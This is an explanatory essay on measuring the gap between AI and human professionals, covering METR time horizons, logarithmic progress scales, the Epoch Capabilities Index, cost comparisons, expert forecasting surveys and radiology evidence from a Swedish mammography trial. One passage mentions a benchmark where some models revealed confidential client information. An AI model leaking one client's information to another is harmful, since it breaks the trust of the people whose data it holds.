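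The same two numbers determine both the 50% and 80% horizons, so the two are less independent than they look. The formula becomes useless for higher success rates. It would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a January list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. An employer who needs 99 good tax returns out of 100 can't use METR's chart to find out whether an AI system is reliable enough.

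### From one hour to eight, with forty as the goal

Suppose that AI's time horizon has risen from 1 hour to 8, and that the goal is 40 hours, a working week. In hours, AI has covered 7 of the 39 hours between the start and the goal:

(8 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 18%

In logarithms, the answer is three times as large:

(ln 8 − ln 1) / (ln 40 − ln 1) = 56%

The second calculation counts doublings. Going from 1 hour to 8 takes three doublings, and going from 1 to 40 takes about 5.3, so 8 hours is more than halfway to 40 by this count. Two people who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about whether AI is more than halfway to 40 hours if they use different calculations.

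The starting point also matters, especially on a logarithmic scale. If progress began at a horizon of one minute, AI has covered 20% of the distance on a scale of hours and 79% on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale can't start at zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so anyone who quotes such a percentage has to state the starting point.

Hours are the natural unit for describing how large a piece of work AI can take on, but they give strange results as a measure of progress. Lewis points out that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6 in METR's corrected figures. In minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which seems much more reasonable.

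Lewis also suggests why the logarithm of the time a task takes might be a good measure of the underlying ability. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall a multiplication that a child needs seconds to work out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. If this pattern holds, each doubling of the horizon would be a roughly equal step in ability. The analogy with research on how long people take to answer test questions is plausible, but it doesn't establish that AI's ability works the same way.

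Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in task length are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time, so the 56% is a fairer measure of progress on METR's tasks than the 18%. But none of those 228 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, so the data don't cover the 40-hour goal.

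### Where time horizons break down

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is roughly true for software, but the task length at which AI starts to fail differs greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons for visual computer use, in which the AI reads a screen and clicks on things, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon for software would correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes for visual computer use.

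This helps to explain a result from Epoch AI's trial of AI agents on Anson Ho's job. The agents failed to publish an article on two websites, a task that takes Ho about two hours, when the best time horizon for software tasks was about five hours. Anyone who treated five hours as a general measure would have expected them to succeed more often than not. Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, so agents have improved a great deal since then, but equal growth rates also keep the ratio between the two horizons the same.

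On the Remote Labor Index, the assumption fails altogether. The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken the professional and found that each model's success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A success rate that stays at 16% never crosses 50%, so it gives no time horizon, and a rising rate would imply that longer projects are easier. The models could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours.

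These findings are compatible with METR's. METR's tasks are all of similar kinds, so a longer task mostly has more steps that can go wrong. The 240 freelance projects come from 23 fields, so success probably depends more on whether AI can do that kind of work at all than on how much of it there is. Success might still fall with length within a single field, but there are only about ten projects per field to check this.

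The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's professionals were new to each task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week on the job. Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders on tasks taken from METR's own code. A task that counts as two hours on METR's scale might therefore take the person who normally does it 12 minutes, and a claim about replacing that person should use the 12-minute figure.

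Work inside companies seems to be harder for AI than the test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work to METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. However, they were extrapolations from the models' scores on a general index, not METR's own measurements, so some of the difference may come from the extrapolation.

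METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results are hard to express in hours, because the time a person spends on a research idea has little to do with whether the idea is good.

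### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines about 50 benchmarks into one number for each AI system. It has to deal with gaps in the data, since most systems have taken only some of the tests, and old and new systems have often taken different ones. Lewis gives the equation that connects them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. The function σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve that METR uses. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a system two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a system one unit below it scores 27%.

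An invented example shows how two systems can be compared without a shared test. System X scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. System Y scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it two units above X. Y also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit above Y. System Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts it level with that benchmark and three units above X. Epoch's software does the same for about 200 systems at once, finding the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

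In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150. The index's zero is arbitrary, and an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, so Fable 5.2's 16% higher score does not mean it is 16% more capable than GPT-5. Differences between scores are more informative. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equalled about four months of progress at that rate.

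The spacing of scores on the index depends on the S-shaped curve, which Epoch chose by convention, so five points may not always represent the same amount of capability. Lewis notes that a curve made of straight lines fits the benchmark scores about equally well and would space the systems differently. The order would hardly change, but a claim such as "progress has doubled in speed" depends on the spacing. New benchmarks can also change the spacing. Many of those added since 2024 test reasoning, which newer models are good at, and Lewis suspects that this explains part of the index's apparent acceleration that year. The evidence fits that explanation, but Lewis acknowledges that it also fits a real acceleration.

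The index assumes that a single quantity explains most of the differences between systems. This works fairly well because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If ability has two dimensions, however, the index can put systems in the wrong order for a particular job:

| | Coding | Judgment | Index (three quarters coding) | Job (three quarters judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
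| System X | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| System Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The numbers are invented, but in CoworkerBench the index poorly predicted which models kept information confidential. A law firm that chose its system by the index might get one that programs very well but reveals one client's information to another.

The index also has no value for a human professional, because the scores come from AI systems. An accountant could take the benchmarks, but would probably do well on tax questions and very badly on graduate-level physics. The best single value of C for those results would not describe the accountant's ability in either subject. So the index can show that one AI system is ahead of another, but not how far either is from an accountant.

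### Cost for equal quality

Money avoids some of these difficulties. An employer can ask what it costs to get work of a professional's standard with AI and without it. Suppose that the AI prepares a return, someone checks it, and the accountant redoes it from the beginning if it is bad. The expected cost is:

a + k + (1 − p)H

Here a is the cost of the AI's attempt, k is the cost of the check, p is the AI's success rate, and H is what the accountant charges for a return. If H is $200, a is $5, k is $35 and p is 50%, the cost is $140, or 70% of the accountant's price. AI saves money whenever p is greater than (a + k)/H, which is 20% in this case. If the check cost $100, the firm would pay $205, or $200 if the AI's attempt were free, so it would save nothing either way.

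Costs are on a ratio scale, so "30% cheaper" can be taken literally. In TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 1/32 as much as the experts, and its results were no worse.

The unit relies on people recognising equal quality and on the check catching every serious error. It also depends on wages, as Nissan's use of robots did, so a rise in accountants' pay would make AI relatively cheaper even if the AI had not improved. The unit can also hide near misses, because if the accountant always starts again, a return with one wrong number costs the firm as much as a page of nonsense.

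Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option for AI in general, because people care more about their jobs and bills than about index points. But these measures are a poor guide to capability. As time horizons rose from about one hour to five hours, METR's studies of programmers using AI found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, with many caveats. The price of a task doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty for AI, either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and whether models succeeded at it.

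### Years until parity

People outside the field often want the gap in years, which can be estimated from time horizons. Going from an 8-hour horizon to a 40-hour one takes 2.3 doublings. By METR's estimates, that is about 15 months at the rate since 2019, 10 months at the rate since 2023, or 7 months at the rate since 2024. If the employer needs 80% success, and success falls as gradually with task length as it did for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon has to be about ten times longer. That takes another 3.4 doublings, or 14 more months at the rate since 2023.

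All of this assumes that the trend continues, and even short forecasts can miss. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the longest horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered that forecast much too low. Longer forecasts are more sensitive to their assumptions. METR notes that in one well-known model of AI progress, changing one assumption about how fast growth speeds up moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

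Many kinds of work have no trend to extend. Ho used METR's horizons to help forecast when AI could rebuild the interactive web page, because the page was a well-defined piece of software. For writing an article, Ho found no comparable trend and relied on intuition. The resulting dates look equally precise, though the evidence behind them is very different.

Two forecasts for the same year may also concern different goals. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* projects that by 2030 AI will do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time. METR's original trend also pointed to 2030 as the year AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The first forecast is about minimally acceptable work on a wide range of office tasks, and the second is about an even chance of success on very long software projects, so neither gives a date when AI will match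 an accountant.

It is unclear what such long horizons mean. METR's January note discusses whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or without any. METR's results could not distinguish the two because none of its tasks involved working with a person over several rounds.

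## How unspecified claims about progress mislead

Before METR began measuring time horizons, people who wanted to know how far AI was from human ability often had to ask AI researchers to guess. In his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson asked for that guess as a percentage. Hanson, who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, estimated that research on reasoning with probabilities had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A few other AI veterans at a conference he attended roughly agreed.

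Hanson asked specialists in other subfields the question and kept adding their answers to the post until 2017. The table shows some of these answers. The last column shows how much longer each subfield would need at the same average speed.

| Year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
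| 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | 0 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |

If a subfield covers a share f of the distance in T years, the whole distance takes T/f years, so the time remaining is:

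T/f − T

At a rate of 5% every 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years, so 380 years remain after the first 20. Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical and concluded that we probably had "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries".

Hanson sensibly asked people to judge their subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out an area that happened to do well and call it a field. But each person still had to decide what human level meant and how to measure the distance to it. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which lists the answers, gives no percentage for Peter Norvig of Google. He thought that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, that deeper question answering had far to go, and that search engines had long surpassed people at finding relevant pages.

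### From 24 years to 372

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers a similar question. It let them count from whenever they had entered their subfield. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later extrapolated both sets of answers from 2020:

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 |
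| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The 372 years match an answer of 5% given in 2012, since eight of the 380 years had passed by 2020.

Some of the difference comes from who answered. Hanson asked only people with twenty years' experience, and applying the same rule to the 2016 survey raises its median from 36 years to 142. That median comes from only eight people, too few to be reliable, and is still far below Hanson's 372. Hanson's sample also included knowledge representation and analogical reasoning, subfields that nobody in the 2016 survey named.

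Experience matters so much partly because the method assumes progress at a constant speed. Suppose a researcher with five years in a subfield thinks it has covered 15% of the distance since they joined, and one with twenty years thinks it has covered 12%. Their percentages are close, but the method gives about 24 years for the newcomer and 143 for the veteran. If most of the progress was recent, the veteran's average includes many slow years from before the newcomer joined. AI Impacts also considers that newcomers may overrate recent advances.

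Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress in their subfield had sped up, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample for whom AI Impacts recorded a view on speed. Even moderate acceleration would bring the projected dates much closer. Suppose a subfield's pace doubles every five years. In twenty years it covers 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, where one unit is the progress made in the first five years. If those 15 units are 5% of the whole, 285 remain, and the subfield covers them in about 21 years, instead of the 380 it would take if progress continued at 5% every twenty years.

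The lack of an agreed unit is harder to correct for. A rise in the time horizon from 1 hour to 8 is 18% of the way to 40 hours if one counts hours, but 56% if one counts doublings, and Hanson's respondents didn't have hours to count. In 2016, researchers who named the whole of machine learning as their subfield gave answers that implied 32 years to human level, while those who named something narrower implied 44. If the whole field includes its parts, it can't reach human level before they do, which suggests that people were using different measures.

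### What happened to the forecasts

If progress continued at a constant speed, the 2013 answer for natural language processing implied human-level ability by 2093, and the 2016 answer for language implied it by 2196. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed parity with professionals on GDPval's mostly written tasks. AI still makes mistakes with language that people wouldn't, but a forecast of another 70 or 170 years is no longer plausible. These results don't show whether the answers about robotic grasping, which implied a century, were also too long.

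Mathematics offers a clearer test because people can agree on whether someone has proved a theorem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey in which researchers estimated when AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million award for each. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050.

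The survey ran again in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the more than 1,000 researchers who answered that December gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That was less than two years after the survey and more than two decades before the median date.

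Todd compared other forecasts from the previous 18 months with events and found that most, including Todd's own, predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

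### Every task or every occupation

The 2023 survey also shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen groups of researchers about two milestones that sound almost the same:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
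| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The instructions for both questions were to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Yet the dates for even odds are 69 years apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 77-year gap in the 2016 survey, with forecasts of 45 years for every task and 122 years for every occupation.

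Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before answering about occupations in general, researchers had estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. These concrete examples may have made automation seem harder. Some researchers may also have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

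Forecasts can also change with the wording of the question, even when the milestone stays the same. When Grace and colleagues asked in how many years there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they instead asked how likely this was by particular future years, the answers implied 34 years.

A writer can therefore choose a date to suit the argument. VentureBeat put only the 20-year forecast for tasks in its headline, and a sceptic could quote only the 2116 date for jobs. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combines the answers to both questions to get a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting a median year alone. The wide range gives a better idea of what the researchers believed, although combining the answers doesn't explain why they differ.

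Definitions also change as people repeat results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports the 69-year gap but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. That definition comes from an older survey, and Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their own was more demanding. The easier definition makes the gap look reasonable, because AI ought to match a typical person in most professions well before it beats everyone in all of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined "human-level" differently again, as doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

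### Two forecasts from 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, but forecasters define the details differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the group's own forecast dates for two other milestones.

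| | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research | Virtually all tasks |
| Human standard | A professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | A team of the world's best researchers, working without AI | Top human experts |
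| Forecast | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The experts' forecast of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 are for different things, but someone who hears only the dates might conclude that they disagree by 23 years. Both forecasts could be right, because an AI company might prefer AI to its human researchers before any system can do the work of accountants and lawyers.

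The forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is harder to reconcile with the experts' answers. AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything would also beat a 90th-percentile professional at nine tasks out of ten. So if the two groups agreed about how AI will develop, the AI Futures Project should expect its milestone no earlier than the experts expect theirs. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. This implies a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), while the AI Futures Project gave its milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028.

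The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone also requires that the system be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and that most of the panel agree that it is AGI. These conditions might delay the milestone by some years, but they probably can't account for the whole difference, so the groups disagree about what will happen as well as about definitions.

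Some of that disagreement may come from the dates of the forecasts. The experts answered in April and May. Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In August, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Asking the experts again would show how much of the gap comes from the newer evidence.

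The figure of 2050 is also easy to misquote, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date for even odds to about 2057, assuming the probability rises steadily between the dates the experts gave. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a second definition in a footnote, which requires the AI to exceed top human performance. This is stricter than requiring it to match the 90th percentile, because an accountant at that level is very good but still worse than one in ten colleagues.

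### What people disagree about

Benchmark scores may not settle such disputes. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally good at predicting benchmark scores for 2025. Both groups predicted the scores roughly correctly but disagreed about what would follow from them.

The AI Futures Project's own method has the same difficulty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used METR's time horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. They acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

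One solution is to specify a milestone and ask what would happen if AI reached it. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if AI reached certain levels of ability at AI research. Since everyone assumes the same milestone, differences in their answers come from their beliefs about its consequences.

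Forecasts of AI progress are harder to compare when people are answering about different things. In a survey for *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups were asked about the same milestone, so they probably disagree about AI, although some may have a stricter idea of "Nobel-level" than others. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. This gap is harder to interpret because the jobs differ, so a programmer and a nurse could agree about what AI will be able to do and still give different answers.

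### Recurring errors

People often change the dimension they are comparing after a new result. Suppose a sceptic says in 2024 that AI is far from matching mathematicians because it can't prove important theorems, and in 2026 that it is far from matching them because it can't choose worthwhile problems. The second claim may well be true, but it's new, and the sceptic should admit that the first no longer holds. Enthusiasts do the same when they respond to an agent's failure at office work by pointing to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hanson's rule about judging a subfield by its old definition guards against both.

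Undefined forecasts make this error almost unavoidable. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. To grade this one, someone will have to choose a definition after seeing what AI can do. By contrast, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, could check their scenario AI 2027 because it included dated numbers. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

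People often quote old scores as current ones. The record on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, so someone who quoted the launch result in August 2026 understated the best AI's success rate by a factor of six. Forecasts go out of date too. The 2047 date for machines that can do every task comes from answers researchers gave in 2023, before any of the systems in current benchmarks existed.

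A low score is also poor evidence of slow progress, because it doesn't show how fast the score is rising. A system that scores 2% and doubles its score every six months will reach 32% in two years. Todd describes making this mistake by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although it was a doubling, the same step on the trend as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and was 94% in September 2026.

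Experts made a similar mistake about hard programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one recent set of these problems. Later scores could be lower because the problems change over time, but the prediction that 33% would take about five years was clearly too cautious.

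The opposite error is to treat a high score as evidence that AI will replace professionals. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on total economic output or employment by now, although many of them had badly underestimated AI's scores. A forecast about jobs needs assumptions about employers, customers and the rest of the work, which a maths score doesn't provide. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is the best-known case of drawing a conclusion about a profession too quickly from a capability.

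### When a loose claim is fair

"AI is still far from doing this job" can be a fair summary of many separate weaknesses, and it can mislead less than a precise figure that measures the wrong thing. Epoch AI's staff could have said it in October 2026, when the best models met 65% of the criteria but produced nothing that the staff would have accepted from an employee. Quoting only the 65% would have given many readers a worse idea of the results.

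In a 2012 post, Hanson described a program, shown at a conference, that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges considered 26.7% of its sentences true and thought that only 7.9% described an important event in the video. Hanson called this impressive for such a hard problem but added that "we have a long way to go". Readers could understand that remark without a unit of distance because the post gave the test, the date and the scores.

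Loose summaries can also be more accurate than confident forecasts. Opinion about AGI swung from excitement in early 2025 to scepticism later that year, then back again in early 2026. Looking back, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, wrote that AI had "just gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month". This summary has no scale or human standard, but a reader who believed it would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who followed the swings in opinion.

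These summaries describe the present or the recent past, and they become unreliable when someone uses them to calculate a date or choose a career. Hanson's respondents may have been right about how little their programs could do, but that didn't justify dividing twenty years by 5%. Readers also can't tell when to abandon a loose claim. Someone who has only said that an AI system is "far" from matching professionals can keep saying so after developers fix three of its five known weaknesses, whereas a list of all five would show that the gap had narrowed.

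## Stating the gap so that it can be checked, with radiologists as the example

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped to make modern AI possible, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. A fuller, slightly paraphrased version in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* adds that it might take ten, and the person who posted it noted that people could test the forecast in November 2026. That month has passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, reports that US radiologists are still in demand and earned an average of $571,000 in 2025.

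Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the other two AI researchers on stage objected. He separates the forecast that AI would do the diagnostic work from the advice to stop training people, which also depended on many things outside Hinton's field. But even the forecast left out details such as which scans AI would read and what "better" meant. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a model released in 2017 could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The forecast therefore came true within about a year if Hinton meant that sort of task, but it had not come true after ten years if he meant everything a radiologist reads.

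The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis but had the general direction right. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks he underestimated the time by a factor of about three, which would move the date to around 2031. However, Digital Watch describes the original forecast as AI largely replacing radiologists, which is different from AI outperforming them, and nobody can check the new date without first choosing between the two.

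### From a loose claim to a checkable one

To make such a claim checkable, write down eight things before looking at any results:

1. List the tasks and their weights. The weights can be hours of work, or the claim can require AI to manage every task.
2. Describe the work product. For a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), it is a decision on whether to call the woman back for more tests. For a CT scan, it is a signed report.
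3. Choose the human standard, such as one radiologist, two radiologists reading the same scan, or a specialist in the organ concerned.
4. Set the quality and reliability required. A missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are different errors, so each needs its own limit.
5. State the conditions, including whether AI can see the patient's earlier scans and whether it can pass difficult cases to a person.
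6. Choose the unit, such as cancers found per 1,000 women or radiologists' hours per 1,000 scans.
7. Give the date and the AI system.
8. Name a result that would prove the claim wrong.

Starting with the tasks makes it harder to pick only those that somebody has already tested. The last step stops people from changing the claim after a surprising result.

The limits on errors should be ones that radiologists can meet too. Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* puts the average human error rate on diagnostic images at 3–5%, so radiologists would also fail a standard of no errors.

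### How radiologists spend their time

For the first step, O\*NET lists radiologists' tasks but doesn't give the hours spent on each. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) estimates those hours by averaging two studies in which observers timed radiologists at work. One study followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, and the other a single specialist in training.

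| Part of the job | Share of time | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images, performing procedures and reporting | 66.7% | Many studies of accuracy; a 15% gain in productivity when AI drafts X-ray reports |
| Choosing examinations and scanner settings | 6.2% | AI could choose the settings for 69% of studies with 95% accuracy |
| Consulting colleagues, technologists and patients | 11.1% | No published measurements of the time AI saves |
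| Other work and personal time | 15.9% | Not part of the estimate |

Other studies give quite different weights. Mousa cites one from 2012 in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Part of the difference is that Langlotz's largest category includes procedures, such as using live images to guide a needle to a tumour. None of the AI applications Langlotz considers performs a procedure. The weights also vary between radiologists, because some read scans from home all day while others spend much of the week treating patients.

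Signing a report takes a radiologist very little time, so leaving it out barely changes an estimate of the hours AI could save. But other doctors rely on the signature because it means that a radiologist has accepted responsibility for the report. A claim that AI can replace radiologists therefore has to cover signing, since a hospital without radiologists would need someone or something else to take that responsibility.

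### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on AI in everyday radiology comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual system or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

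| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers is not. Its confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support would not raise the number of interval cancers by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is only just within that margin.

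The table also implies how many cancers screening found in each group. If 82 interval cancers are the 19.5% that screening with AI missed, there were about 420 cancers in total, and screening found about 338. The same calculation gives about 262 for the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers.

The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the mismatch, but many of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to find out which is more common.

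The well-known 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload comes from an earlier analysis, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* dates to 2023. It covered the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the new system could have cut readings by at most half. A 44% cut means 1.12 readings per mammogram instead of 2, so about seven in eight mammograms had only one reader.

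The trial is strong evidence that AI and, in most cases, one radiologist can find at least as many cancers as two radiologists, with no more false alarms. It is also evidence that AI reduces the hours of reading in screening programmes that use two readers per mammogram. The same system would save no readings in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The trial provides no direct evidence about AI reading mammograms alone, and it involved only one country and one AI system.

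### AI reading without a radiologist

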